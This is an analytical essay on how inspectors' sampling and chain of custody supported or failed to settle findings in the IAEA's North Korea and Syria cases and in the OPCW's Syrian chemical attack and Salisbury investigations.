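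North Korea said that its scientists had separated a few grams of plutonium in 1975 from the fuel of a Soviet-supplied research reactor, and that waste from that work had mixed with newer waste. It also said that the IAEA had not properly accounted for variations in irradiation. It supplied few operating records to support either claim.

Some American and IAEA officials thought that North Korea's account of the reactor's operation, if true, could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove-box measurements. Scientists had separated the 1975 plutonium in a different building. Even if some of it had reached the glove boxes, it would only have made the swipes look older, so it could not have produced the 1991 date. For example, if 5% of the plutonium-241 on a swipe dated from 1975 and the rest from 1990, the swipe would appear to date from 1989.

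The swipes showed when someone had purified plutonium but not how much. IAEA inspectors worked out two scenarios. In one, the plant had processed more fuel from the research reactor than North Korea declared, which would have yielded at most a few tens of grams. In the other, it had processed more rods from the Yongbyon reactor, possibly yielding several kilograms.

### The special inspection

Measuring the remaining waste would have helped the IAEA choose between the scenarios, because the amount of waste grows with the amount of fuel processed. Albright estimated that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms of plutonium, which is 60 to 130 times what it declared. With a difference that large, even a rough measurement would have been useful.

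American satellite photographs showed two probable waste sites near the plant, neither of which North Korea had declared. Soil and landscaping covered one. At the other, earth piled around the lower floor made a two-storey building look like it had only one storey. Inspectors had visited that building in September 1992, before they saw the photographs, and noticed nothing unusual. They had no equipment for finding a hidden basement.

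North Korea had invited the IAEA to visit any site, but withdrew the offer when the agency asked to examine these two. North Korea called them military sites and objected that inspecting them would serve to confirm espionage information. On 25 February 1993 the IAEA's Board demanded a special inspection, a non-routine visit that the agency can request when it lacks the information to do its job. Albright gives the deadline as 25 March, but Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, gives it as three months.

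North Korea gave notice on 12 March that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in breach and reported it to the UN Security Council. The Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, merely to "invite" North Korea to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June and accepted normal inspections of its declared sites, but not of the two waste sites.

In 1994 the IAEA lost another chance to check the declaration. North Korea was about to unload the Yongbyon reactor and claimed that almost all the fuel had been there since 1986. The IAEA wanted to take a few hundred rods from specific positions and measure their irradiation. Because radiation varies across a reactor, a lightly irradiated rod might be a recent replacement or an original rod from a position that received little radiation. Inspectors could tell which only if they knew the rod's position.

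North Korea offered to let inspectors sample the rods once they were in the storage pond. The IAEA refused, because measurements would be "meaningless" without a record of each rod's position in the reactor. North Korea then unloaded the reactor so quickly that by 2 June the agency could no longer select the rods it wanted. Inspectors could still watch over the rods in the pond, but nobody could re-establish which position each had come from, so custody procedures that started there would have been too late to preserve the evidence the agency needed.

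An agreement with the United States in October 1994 froze the Yongbyon plants and postponed access to the waste sites until a consortium had built a significant part of two new power reactors. Fischer expected this construction to take at least five to seven years. The IAEA had still not inspected either site when North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

### The particles at Dair Alzour

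The Yongbyon reactor was also the likely model for a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, that Israel bombed on 6 September 2007. The IAEA first heard in April 2008 that the building might have been a reactor. By then Syria had removed or buried the wreckage and levelled the ground. It let inspectors in for one day, 23 June 2008, to take environmental samples.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008), the first in a series of reports with that title, stated that several laboratories had found "a significant number" of particles of processed natural uranium. Syria replied that there were very few particles, with three in one sample and none in four others taken within 30 metres. It said the "only explanation" was that Israel's missiles had carried the uranium.

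If three particles had fallen at random on five equally effective swipes, the chance of all three landing on the same one would be 1/5 × 1/5, or 4%, so the uranium was probably spread in patches. A piece of debris, a worker's boots or a dirty cloth might have left such a patch, so the pattern by itself does little to support the missile explanation. The IAEA reported in February 2009 that the laboratories had since found more particles on the samples.

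### Why missiles were an unlikely source

The IAEA judged the missile explanation improbable on several grounds. In 2009 it cited the isotopic composition, chemical composition and shape of the particles, all of which were inconsistent with uranium munitions. In its May 2011 report it cited their shape and how they were distributed over the site. It published no measurements, but general knowledge about munitions suggests what it was looking for:

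| Evidence | Expected from uranium munitions | What the IAEA reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isotopes | Usually depleted uranium, with about 0.2 to 0.3% uranium-235 | Natural uranium, with about 0.7% |
| Chemistry | Often traces of an alloying metal such as titanium | Inconsistent with munitions |
| Shape | Fragments and droplets from burning metal | Inconsistent with munitions |
| Distribution | Concentrated around the points of impact | Unlikely for munitions |

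The isotopes are the strongest of the four kinds of evidence. The difference is more than a factor of two, far larger than the usual error in measuring a single particle. Israel could in theory have used natural uranium, but the other three kinds of evidence would still count against the explanation. The IAEA also considered whether the aircraft might have scattered the uranium, and again found it improbable (IAEA, 2010).

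Syria could have tested its explanation that the uranium particles came from Israeli munitions. The IAEA asked for access to the debris, the salvaged equipment and the remains of the munitions, but Syria never provided it. A missile fragment containing natural uranium would have been strong evidence for Syria. When the IAEA asked Israel what its munitions contained, Israel answered only that it "could not have been the source" of the particles. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the raid until 2018.

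Israel's bombing weakened the evidence by destroying the building and by giving Syria an explanation for any uranium in the ruins. The IAEA complained that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

### A challenge to the inspectors' cloths

Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, raised the possibility that the inspectors had brought the uranium with them, which Syria itself did not allege. He relied on an account of how a senior inspector had taken one of the samples. He suggested that the cloth might have been contaminated before the inspector arrived, by accident or on purpose, or might have picked up uranium in the inspector's pocket.

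This is a real custody objection, because a cloth in a pocket is outside its sealed bag. The pre-inspection swipe of the inspectors' clothing and any field blanks would be needed to answer it, but the IAEA's reports of 2008, 2009 and 2011 mention neither. The IAEA reported that the particles were of a type missing from Syria's declared stocks, which makes it unlikely that the inspectors picked them up at one of Syria's declared facilities but does not rule out dust from another country.

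By May 2011 the IAEA had evidence beyond the uranium particles. It had matched the building's dimensions to the Yongbyon reactor and found that the pumps and pipes at the river could have cooled a reactor of that size. The samples also contained graphite and stainless steel, but the graphite particles were too small for a purity test and the steel had other possible uses. The IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, but said it could not determine where the uranium particles had come from. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

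### The other particles in Syria

The IAEA settled a similar dispute in Damascus much faster. In 2008 and 2009 inspectors found particles of processed uranium at a small research reactor there. Syria first blamed laboratory reference materials or a shielded transport container, but the IAEA's samples did not support either explanation. Syria then admitted that staff had used uranium concentrate from a phosphoric acid plant at Homs to make tens of grams of a uranium compound without reporting it.

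In April 2011 Syria let inspectors into the Homs plant, where they sampled particular batches of the concentrate. The results were "not inconsistent" with the new account, and the IAEA moved the matter to routine inspection. The cautious wording was appropriate because the samples could show that the concentrate was a possible source, but not that it was the only one. The IAEA could close this case because inspectors could sample the alleged source, whereas Syria never let them sample the missiles at Dair Alzour.

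### Sampling under two governments

The IAEA had asked in May 2008 to visit three other places thought to be connected with Dair Alzour. Satellite images showed that shortly afterwards someone landscaped the ground and took away large containers. Syria did not let inspectors take samples at these places until 2024, when Bashar al-Assad was still president. The inspectors sampled two in June and the third in October.

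Assad fell that December. According to the IAEA's September 2025 report, the samples from one of the three places contained a significant number of processed natural uranium particles, some of them consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making reactor fuel. The agency gave the results to the new government on 4 June 2025 and took more samples at the same place the next day. The new government said it had no information that could explain the particles.

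The missile explanation could not account for the findings at the related places, because the 2007 raid had hit only Dair Alzour. It remained Syria's explanation for Dair Alzour itself, but the people who had offered it were gone, and their successors could not defend it or, at first, offer another.

On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the IAEA about another site, which it had never declared, and invited inspectors to examine it. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026). At Dair Alzour, excavation had uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor by 29 August, according to *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (Associated Press, 2026). The IAEA also concluded that one of the three related places had been used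 for converting uranium or making fuel. If this was where the particles were found, the inspectors had interpreted the 2024 samples correctly.

The IAEA reported on 1 September 2026 that it had resolved its outstanding questions and confirmed that the bombed building was a reactor under construction. Eight days later the Board agreed by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance, according to Reuters' *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026). Grossi said that the reactor had been almost complete and that it was "very possible" the former authorities had set off explosions to obstruct an investigation, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026).

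### What access added

Neither North Korea nor Syria made the custody record the main target of its defence. North Korea would have found a custody challenge difficult, because the swipes came from inside its own glove boxes, which held far more plutonium than an inspector's sleeve was likely to carry in. A challenge would have been easier for Syria, where the site had been bombed and few particles were found, but Syria instead disputed where the particles came from.

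| Dispute | The government's explanation | Where inspectors needed to go | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yongbyon | Old waste and misread irradiation | Two waste sites, and the reactor, to select fuel rods | Waste sites refused; inspectors could watch part of the unloading but not select rods |
| Damascus research reactor | Unreported work with concentrate from Homs | The Homs plant | April 2011 |
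| Dair Alzour | Israeli missiles | The debris, three related places and an undeclared store | 2024 to 2026 |

Further analysis of the 2008 cloths might have measured the particles better, but it could not have revealed 73 tonnes of metal in a store the IAEA did not know about. More swipes from the North Korean glove boxes also could not have distinguished grams of plutonium from kilograms.

Syria's new government had reason to cooperate, since it wanted the non-compliance finding lifted and had no stake in defending Assad. But inspectors did not have to trust its motives, because they could count and measure the fuel rods. A document or confession from the same government would have been easier to dispute.

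The metal does not directly show how uranium reached the ground at Dair Alzour, and it makes the missile explanation unnecessary without disproving it. The IAEA could test that explanation further by comparing impurities in the fuel rods with those in any particles left from 2008. A match would also answer Jenkins, because uranium from an inspector's pocket is very unlikely to have come from a store that inspectors first entered 18 years later.

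## Chemical samples from the war in Syria

Much of the evidence of chemical attacks in Syria broke down within days or weeks, whereas the IAEA could still count uranium fuel rods there 18 years after it first took swipe samples. Fighters and rescuers also usually reached the attack sites before investigators did. How much the investigators could prove depended heavily on who had collected the samples. UN inspectors collected their own in Ghouta in 2013. In Khan Shaykhun in 2017, the OPCW relied partly on samples from both sides of the war. In Douma in 2018, its inspectors collected their own, but not until two weeks after the attack.

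### Ghouta, 2013

Rockets hit opposition-held suburbs of Damascus in the Ghouta area early on 21 August 2013. A UN mission with experts from the OPCW and the World Health Organization was already in the city to investigate earlier allegations. During a daily five-hour ceasefire, the team spent two hours in the suburb of Moadamiyah on 26 August and five and a half hours in Zamalka and Ein Tarma on 28 and 29 August, according to the United Nations (2013). The team collected 30 environmental samples, including soil, metal fragments, wipes and fabric. It also examined 36 survivors and obtained blood from 34 of them, urine from 15 and hair from three.

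The chemists had prepared the solvent-soaked wipes in advance, sealed them in clean vials and filmed themselves doing it. At least one inspector stayed with the samples until the team sealed them at its office. The team handed all the samples, with the environmental ones still unsplit, to OPCW Laboratory staff at Rotterdam airport while Syrian representatives watched. The laboratory then divided the samples for analysis abroad. Two designated laboratories received environmental samples and two others received blood and urine.

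The published timelines differ slightly. The UN dated the airport handover to 31 August, but Gregg (2014), who headed the OPCW Laboratory, wrote in *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the samples arrived there late on 30 August. The UN date is more likely, since the team left Syria on the 31st. The difference does not affect the chemistry, but an accused government could use it to question the record.

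The blanks were two samples of solvent, four unused wipes and a soil from the OPCW Laboratory, and all were clean. The OPCW Laboratory had also added diisopropyl ethylphosphonate to a control soil. This chemical differs by one carbon atom from DIMP, a by-product of making sarin, and both environmental laboratories identified it correctly.

| Result | Moadamiyah | Zamalka and Ein Tarma |
| --- | --- | --- |
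| Environmental samples | 13 | 17 |
| With intact sarin, laboratory 1 | 0 | 10 |
| With intact sarin, laboratory 2 | 0 | 17 |
| Blood samples | 15 | 19 |
| Showing sarin exposure, laboratory 3 | 14 | 15 |
| Showing sarin exposure, laboratory 4 | 15 | 16 |

The UN concluded that there was "clear and convincing evidence" of rockets containing sarin in all three suburbs. The evidence is much stronger for Zamalka and Ein Tarma than for Moadamiyah. Laboratory 1 found a breakdown product and DIMP even in the seven Zamalka and Ein Tarma samples where it found no intact sarin. In Moadamiyah, only five of the 13 samples contained any sarin-related chemical, and the two laboratories agreed on only one of those five.

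Decay alone cannot explain the difference, because the team sampled Moadamiyah two or three days before the other suburbs. A better explanation is that the team found a rocket motor there but no warhead. The rocket had apparently hit a neighbouring building first, where the warhead either worked or broke off. This explanation is incomplete, though, because the team sampled that building too.

The finding for Moadamiyah therefore depends mostly on blood samples. Doctors in the opposition areas chose 80 survivors, and the mission picked 36 of them, so the percentages do not describe the whole population. But local staff drew the blood in front of inspectors, and traces of sarin bound to proteins in a living person's blood would be very hard to fake.

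The rocket parts were easier to tamper with. People had walked over the sites and moved fragments, and some arrived carrying suspected munitions while the inspectors were working. The Moscow Times (2013) reported that a UN spokesman, Martin Nesirky, said the team had meticulously documented the chain of custody for every environmental and biomedical sample. The documentation he described began when the samples were collected, so it did not cover what had happened to the fragments before then.

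Russia accepted that someone had used sarin but blamed the rebels. The samples could not show who had used it, and the mission's mandate did not include that question. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, argued from the rocket trajectories in the UN report that the rockets had come from a Republican Guard base.

### Samples from governments in 2013

The same mission also received samples and results from governments. The United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013) sets out the mission's rule that it would rely on outside material only if it could "independently and unambiguously" verify the chain of custody. Russia had reported sarin from Khan al-Asal, where Syria blamed the rebels, and France had reported sarin from Saraqueb, where the opposition blamed the government. Under this rule, the mission relied on neither country's samples.

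Blood samples could partly get around the rule, because DNA can show whose blood they contain. Syria supplied four samples that it said its doctors had taken from soldiers after an attack in Jobar on 24 August 2013, and all four tested positive for sarin exposure. The mission drew new blood from the same four men on 28 September. DNA confirmed that the old and new samples matched, but only one of the new samples tested positive.

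The fading is plausible after five weeks, but the DNA could not show when the Syrian doctors had drawn the first samples or what had happened to the tubes afterwards. The mission also could not use soil from the site, because mine clearance had disturbed the ground. It reported "probable use" in Jobar and said it could not link the victims to the alleged event and site. In another case, at Ashrafiah Sahnaya, all five government samples tested positive but all the samples the mission took later tested negative, and the mission said only that its evidence suggested use.

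### Khan Shaykhun, 2017

On 4 April 2017, an attack killed about 100 people in Khan Shaykhun, a town in northern Syria outside government control. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission never visited the town. According to the OPCW (2017), the Director-General decided that the danger of a visit outweighed the benefit, partly because nobody disputed that people had been exposed to sarin or a similar substance.

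The mission instead went to a neighbouring country where some of the casualties had been taken. Its members attended three autopsies within a day or so of the attack. On 8 April they watched hospital staff draw blood from ten patients, and on 1 May they watched a nurse take a sample from a rescuer. All three of the dead and eight of the 11 living people tested positive. The mission had custody of these samples from the start.

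It also accepted samples from others, between one week and two months after the attack. The Syrian Civil Defence, a rescue organisation in opposition areas known as the White Helmets, supplied soil, vegetation and parts of dead animals. Medical groups supplied specimens from 14 patients. The Syrian government supplied soil and metal that it said an unnamed volunteer had collected in the town. The mission sorted the evidence into three grades:

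| Grade | What it included |
| --- | --- |
| Primary | First-hand testimony, and biomedical samples that the team had watched being taken and then kept in its custody |
| Secondary | Samples that witnesses had collected, if testimony and documents, photographs or video supported them |
| Tertiary | Samples with too little support, uncorroborated testimony, open sources and information from governments |

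This approach was more flexible than the UN's in 2013. A sample with an incomplete record could now count as evidence, but it carried less weight than one the team had watched being taken.

DNA again helped to verify the outside specimens. Two of the names on them also appeared among the people whose blood the team had collected itself. The DNA matched for both, with less than a one-in-a-billion probability of a chance match, and both of the team's own samples were positive. The mission therefore accepted as credible the positive results of nine other patients from the same two medical groups.

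One successful check in each group is limited evidence that the other samples were genuine. If three of seven samples were false, a single random check would miss the fraud about 57% of the time, and three random checks would all miss it about 11% of the time. The checks weren't random here, since they depended on shared names, although the medical groups could hardly have known which patients the inspectors would meet.

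### The objections to the Khan Shaykhun samples

Russia objected that inspectors had neither visited the town nor collected the soil, and that people sympathetic to the rebels had held the samples first. This is a serious objection, and the mission acknowledged that it could not fully verify custody before it received the samples.

Some of the results also support the objection. Of the seven patients whose samples came through the Syrian American Medical Society, three had blood that tested negative, although other specimens from them contained a breakdown product of sarin, in two cases in the urine. Gregg's presentation shows breakdown products leaving the urine within days, whereas traces bound to blood proteins last for weeks, so someone with positive urine should normally have positive blood as well. Mislabelling or contamination could explain the mismatch. The mission called these three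 cases inconclusive and excluded them, but decided that they did not need further investigation. It would have been better to find out what went wrong, because the other four patients' samples came through the same group.

The objection matters less for the main finding, because even without outside samples the mission would have had 11 people with signs of exposure to sarin or a similar substance, eight living and three dead. But their blood did not show where the release had happened, so the mission needed witnesses and the soil from a crater in the road to establish the location.

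Syria's own laboratory, the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, reported sarin in two soil samples from the crater. Syria did not deny that sarin was present but disputed its source. One of its witnesses described a cloud over a building he called a "chemical warehouse", and another said that an armed group had stored barrels in a house in the town. Both said they had seen no aircraft until about 11 a.m., hours after the release.

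### What the impurities added

Sarin from different sources may contain different impurities, depending on the ingredients and method. The OPCW found several of the same ones in crater soil from the two opposing sides, and some of them had appeared in the UN's first results from Ghouta:

| Chemical | Likely origin | Civil Defence soil | Government soil | Ghouta, 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
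| Sarin | The agent itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DIMP | By-product of making sarin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diisopropyl dimethylpyrophosphonate | By-product of making sarin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diisopropyl phosphorofluoridate | By-product of sarin or its precursor | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Triisopropyl phosphate | By-product of sarin or its precursor | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Hexafluorophosphate | Side product of making the precursor | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
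| Hexamine | Additive, explosive or fuel | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The mission called the results from the two sides "broadly consistent". The Century Foundation, an American research institute, overstated the match when it wrote that the samples tested identically. Hexafluorophosphate, for example, was found only in the Civil Defence sample. Its absence from the results for the government's soil is weak evidence of a difference, because the OPCW Laboratory had given those samples only a fast screening. In the Ghouta samples, chemists had found hexafluorophosphate only in extracts made with methanol.

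Hexamine is weaker evidence than the other chemicals. Chemists have suggested that Syria used it to neutralise acid in its sarin, but it is also an ingredient of explosives and solid fuel tablets. Three wipes from Moadamiyah contained hexamine but no sarin-related chemicals.

The match between samples from opposing sides is good evidence against the charge that one side tampered with its samples after collecting them. To fake it, the Civil Defence would have had to add the same uncommon by-products that were in soil held by the government it opposed. But both sides said they had taken soil from the same crater, so the match does not rule out that someone planted sarin there before either arrived. Planting alone would not explain the results from the patients' blood, since it would not have poisoned them.

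The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (2018), unlike the Fact-Finding Mission, had a mandate to identify the perpetrators. It compared impurities in the Khan Shaykhun sarin with those in samples of Syria's declared stock of methylphosphonyl difluoride, the precursor that becomes sarin when mixed with isopropyl alcohol. It found that the sarin had most likely been made with precursor from that stock, and held Syria responsible for the release.

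This comparison is more informative than the match between the two soils, because it is evidence against improvised sarin from a rebel workshop. But it identifies the stock, not who used it, so the Mechanism also had to rely on evidence about aircraft and the crater. Syria's defenders could argue that rebels had stolen some of the precursor or copied the recipe. A theft would have been awkward for Assad's government to allege, because it claimed to have declared its whole stock and handed it over for destruction. The Security Council and the OPCW's Executive Council remained deadlocked over Syria's responsibility throughout 2017, according to Hart's *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*. Russia vetoed the renewal of the Mechanism's mandate, which ended that year.

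### Douma, 2018

On 7 April 2018, an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, the last rebel-held town in Eastern Ghouta. Videos showed bodies in an apartment building with a yellow gas cylinder on its roof, and a second cylinder on a bed in another building. The rebels surrendered the town within days. Security problems delayed the OPCW's inspectors, who first reached the sites on 21 April. By then Syrian and Russian forces controlled the town and the dead had been buried.

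The inspectors collected samples at both buildings and kept full custody of them. The laboratories found no nerve agent or related chemicals in these samples or in casualties' blood plasma, but they did find various chlorinated organic compounds. In March 2019 the OPCW concluded in its final report that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine as a weapon, and that it was probably chlorine gas.

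Chlorine use is much harder to prove than sarin use. The gas disperses within hours, leaving only the products of its reactions with wood, paint and fabric. Some of these also come from household bleach, treated water or wood preservatives. The OPCW relied partly on bornyl chloride, an unusual compound that can form when chlorine reacts with a natural resin compound in softwood. Hydrogen chloride can produce it too, so finding bornyl chloride does not by itself prove that chlorine gas was used.

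In 2019, WikiLeaks and others published internal documents from the investigation. They revealed disagreement on several points:

- Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the team, had complained in June 2018 that a redacted draft of the interim report misrepresented the evidence. He objected that the chlorinated compounds were present only in parts per billion.
- Toxicologists whom the team had consulted that month doubted that chlorine explained the victims' rapid collapse and heavy foaming.
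- Ian Henderson, an inspector and engineer, had judged it more probable that someone had placed the cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them.

The dissenters' best argument is that the tiny amounts of common compounds, the symptoms that fit chlorine poorly and the oddly placed cylinders were all evidence against a simple chlorine attack, and that the published reports did not show this disagreement. Russia and Syria argued that rebels had staged the scene.

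The OPCW's best argument is that chlorine-related chemicals, two gas cylinders, damage to the buildings, and witnesses' accounts all pointed to the same event, so its conclusion did not depend on one trace compound. It had also obtained engineering analyses from three independent experts supporting the view that the cylinders were dropped from the air. Fernando Arias, the Director-General, said that Whelan had left before most of the work was done and that Henderson had not been a member of the Fact-Finding Mission.

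An inquiry into the leak reported in February 2020 that the two men had breached their duty of confidentiality, but it did not re-examine the chemistry. The OPCW could have answered the scientific criticism better by publishing the concentrations next to results from unaffected buildings. Whelan's complaint is reasonable as long as nobody can see how much of each compound an ordinary Douma apartment contained.

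The objections differ in what they challenge, and in what evidence could answer them:

| Objection | What it challenges | Evidence that could answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebels, then Syrian and Russian forces, controlled the sites before the inspectors came | Custody before collection | Dated photographs compared with what the inspectors found |
| The chlorinated traces are too small and too common | Interpretation | Background samples, with concentrations |
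| The symptoms do not fit chlorine | Interpretation | Autopsies |
| Someone placed the cylinders by hand | Interpretation | Repeated engineering analysis, flight records and witnesses |
| Managers altered the interim report | Reporting | The drafts, published with the laboratory data |

Critics could dispute the finding without challenging the seals or the handovers. Only the first objection concerns custody, and both sides could raise it. The United States suspected Russia of tampering with the site, while Russia accused the rebels of arranging it.

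In January 2023 the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders on Douma, killing 43 people whom the team had identified by name. The team's first report, on attacks at Ltamenah, had based its conclusions on the "combination, consistency, and corroboration" of all the evidence (OPCW (2020)). This method suits a case like Douma, where no single sample is decisive, but outsiders have to trust the team's judgement because much of the evidence is confidential. Russia rejected the Douma finding. Because the team was part of the OPCW, the dissenters had little reason to think a neutral body had heard them.

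### New evidence since Assad's fall

Witnesses could speak more freely after the government fell in December 2024. In January 2025, three medical workers from Douma told the news agency AFP that the former authorities had pressured them into denying the chemical attack. Syria and Russia had used such testimony to support their account of a staged scene, so the retractions weaken that account. However, the retractions do not resolve Whelan's question about the concentrations, and the witnesses now live under a government that opposes the old one.

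According to UA.News' *Syria says 18 suspects detained over chemical attacks* (2026), Syria's new government has given the OPCW more than 100,000 documents and access to archives and witnesses, and 18 suspects, including senior officers, are in custody. In June 2026 the government began to correct Syria's chemical weapons declaration, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions that it said its predecessor had concealed. On 9 July the OPCW restored Syria's full rights, which it had suspended in 2021. In August, Syria destroyed 42 aerial bombs under OPCW supervision.

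These disclosures are most relevant to Khan Shaykhun. They undermine any defence that Syria had no chemical weapons left by 2017 because it had declared and surrendered them all, but they do not by themselves show that the sarin came from the hidden stock.

Laboratory work could test that link. Syria's cooperation has uncovered precursor materials and weapon remnants, according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), a report by the Syrian state news agency. If any of the sarin precursor survives, the OPCW could collect and seal its own samples and compare their impurities with those from Khan Shaykhun and Ghouta.

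The documents need checking too. Some of the claims about them come from Nidal Sheikhani, who directs the Chemical Violations Documentation Center in Syria. His organisation helped the OPCW find witnesses after the Khan Shaykhun attack, so it is not a new, independent source. The foreign minister has said the previous authorities hid or destroyed records. A flight log or production order would be most useful if inspectors could use it to predict something they could then measure, such as the contents of a particular store.

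### How much a third party's sample can support

Samples that inspectors did not collect should only support findings that would hold without them. The simplest test is to remove those samples and see what evidence is left. At Khan Shaykhun, sarin exposure is still well established, but the link to the crater depends much more on witnesses. In the Jobar case, one positive blood sample remains, and there are no samples from the site.

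A third party's sample can carry more weight if other evidence answers the doubts about it:

| What raises its weight | What it helps exclude | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film of the collection, and an interview with the collector | A mistaken place or label | A staged collection |
| A DNA match with blood the inspectors drew | Blood from the wrong person | The date, and tampering with the tube |
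| The same impurities in a sample from the opposing side | Tampering by one side after collection | Planting at the site beforehand |
| A match with a known stockpile | An unrelated source | Who used the stock |
| Clean samples from nearby places | Ordinary background contamination | Deliberate planting at the impact point |

A sample from the opposing side usually adds the most evidence, provided its collector worked separately and the laboratories compare minor ingredients as well as the agent. Two enemies may both report sarin because the news already has, but they would find it much harder to arrange a match on a by-product that neither knew the laboratories would look for. If no such match is available, inspectors can ask one collector for many samples and check a random selection against their own. A collector who can't predict the selection has a strong reason to hand over only genuine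 samples.

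## Chemical samples in the Salisbury, Navalny and Ukraine cases

Britain, Germany and Ukraine each invited the OPCW to test evidence of chemical attacks for which they blamed Russia. A host that wants inspectors will give them access, which Assad's government often did not. But the host has usually had sole control of the evidence for days or weeks beforehand, so the accused state can claim that the host planted or altered what the inspectors found.

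### Technical assistance visits

A member state can request a technical assistance visit under Article VIII, paragraph 38(e), of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which obliges the Technical Secretariat to give members technical help. This help can include evaluating chemicals that are not on the control lists. The requesting state decides what question the visit should answer. After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the chemical from samples that OPCW experts would collect, according to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018). Britain did not ask the OPCW to determine who had used the chemical.

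The accused state is not legally under inspection, so it has none of an inspected state's rights. It cannot send an observer or keep a portion of each sample. The host, which is also the accuser, can do both, and it decides whether other governments may read the full report.

The OPCW keeps its work separate from the host's. It sends a team of its own officials and does not tell other member states who they are. The team collects and seals its own samples, and the OPCW chooses the laboratories and does not name them. If the team also takes portions of the host's samples, it uses them to check the host's laboratory.

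### Sampling in Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer, Nick Bailey. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down, identified the agent as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. On 12 March the prime minister, Theresa May, said Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible.

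An OPCW advance team arrived on 19 March, and the full team worked from 21 to 23 March. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), it collected three groups of samples:

- Blood from the three patients, after checking their identity against official photo documents.
- Environmental samples from places where contamination seemed likely to remain.
- Portions of samples that the British authorities had already taken.

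The first two groups were in OPCW custody from the start. The custody record for the third began with the British, so the OPCW could use that group to check whether Dstl had analysed its samples correctly, but not whether the samples were genuine.

The team took the sealed samples to the OPCW Laboratory on 23 March. Staff there split them in front of a British expert and gave Britain one portion of each. Two designated laboratories received environmental samples and two others received blood. All four found the nerve agent, according to *OPCW Executive Council meeting* (Wilson, 2018), a statement by Britain's ambassador to the organisation. On 12 April the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the agent.

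Wilson also said that accidental or deliberate contamination was not a concern because the team had used only its own equipment. That is true of the bottles and wipes, but clean equipment does not rule out that someone contaminated a place before the team arrived. Britain had also briefed the inspectors on what Dstl had found. The blood samples depended less on British guidance, since the team could check whose blood it was taking.

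The agent was not yet in the OPCW's analytical database, so the laboratories could not have identified it just by finding a match there. The Secretariat later proposed adding it.

### Russia's objections to the blood and the site

In *Letter dated 19 April 2018 from the Permanent Representative*, Russia's ambassador to the UN, Nebenzia (2018), objected that one victim's blood, unlike that of the more seriously poisoned victim, contained agent that had not broken down 18 days after the poisoning. He suggested that someone had injected the agent into a patient in an artificial coma shortly before the team took the blood.

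Seals do not address this objection, because the alleged tampering came before collection. Medical records could help. Nerve agents block an enzyme called acetylcholinesterase, and the team received the patients' enzyme results from their admission to hospital onward. An injection just before the visit should appear in those results as a new fall in enzyme activity. But the records came from a British hospital, and a government that suspects Britain of injecting a patient is unlikely to trust them.

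Bailey's blood is better evidence against the coma theory, because the laboratories found that he too had been exposed and the theory does not apply to him. According to a chronology that Russia attached to the same letter, the British home secretary had said on 8 March that Bailey was conscious and talking.

Nebenzia also questioned how a chemical that breaks down easily in damp conditions could survive outdoors for almost three weeks. He cited Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had publicised the Novichok programme, but another annex to the letter said Mirzayanov had no real knowledge of such agents. On 18 April, before Nebenzia spoke, Wilson had told the OPCW's Executive Council that earlier Russian claims that the chemical was unstable contradicted the organisation's findings.

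Nebenzia's complaint that Britain was destroying evidence by cleaning the contaminated places has more merit. Britain began decontaminating nine sites in the week of 17 April. It had a good public health reason, but the cleaning meant that a later team could not repeat the sampling. The OPCW had taken its samples nearly a month earlier, and the portions it still held became much more important once the cleaning began.

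### The BZ claim

On 14 April Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told a meeting in Moscow that he had confidential findings from Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical weapons. He said the laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating agent that affects the mind for up to several days, and a precursor of BZ in the samples. McLeish's *The Skripal case* reports that Lavrov also said NATO armies had used BZ as a type of weapon, Russia had never developed or stored it, and the victims' symptoms fitted BZ better.

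The OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, answered four days later. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), he said that the precursor, known as 3Q, was in a control sample prepared by the OPCW Laboratory and had nothing to do with the Salisbury samples. Two designated laboratories had found and reported it. The laboratories had identified no other chemical besides the nerve agent. Wilson said that none of the four laboratories had detected BZ in the Salisbury samples. TASS, Russia's state news agency, reported the explanation the same day.

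The laboratories report on the coded control and blank as well as the real sample. The table shows a simplified case:

| Coded item | What the laboratory reports | What the OPCW's key shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Nerve agent | Sample from Salisbury |
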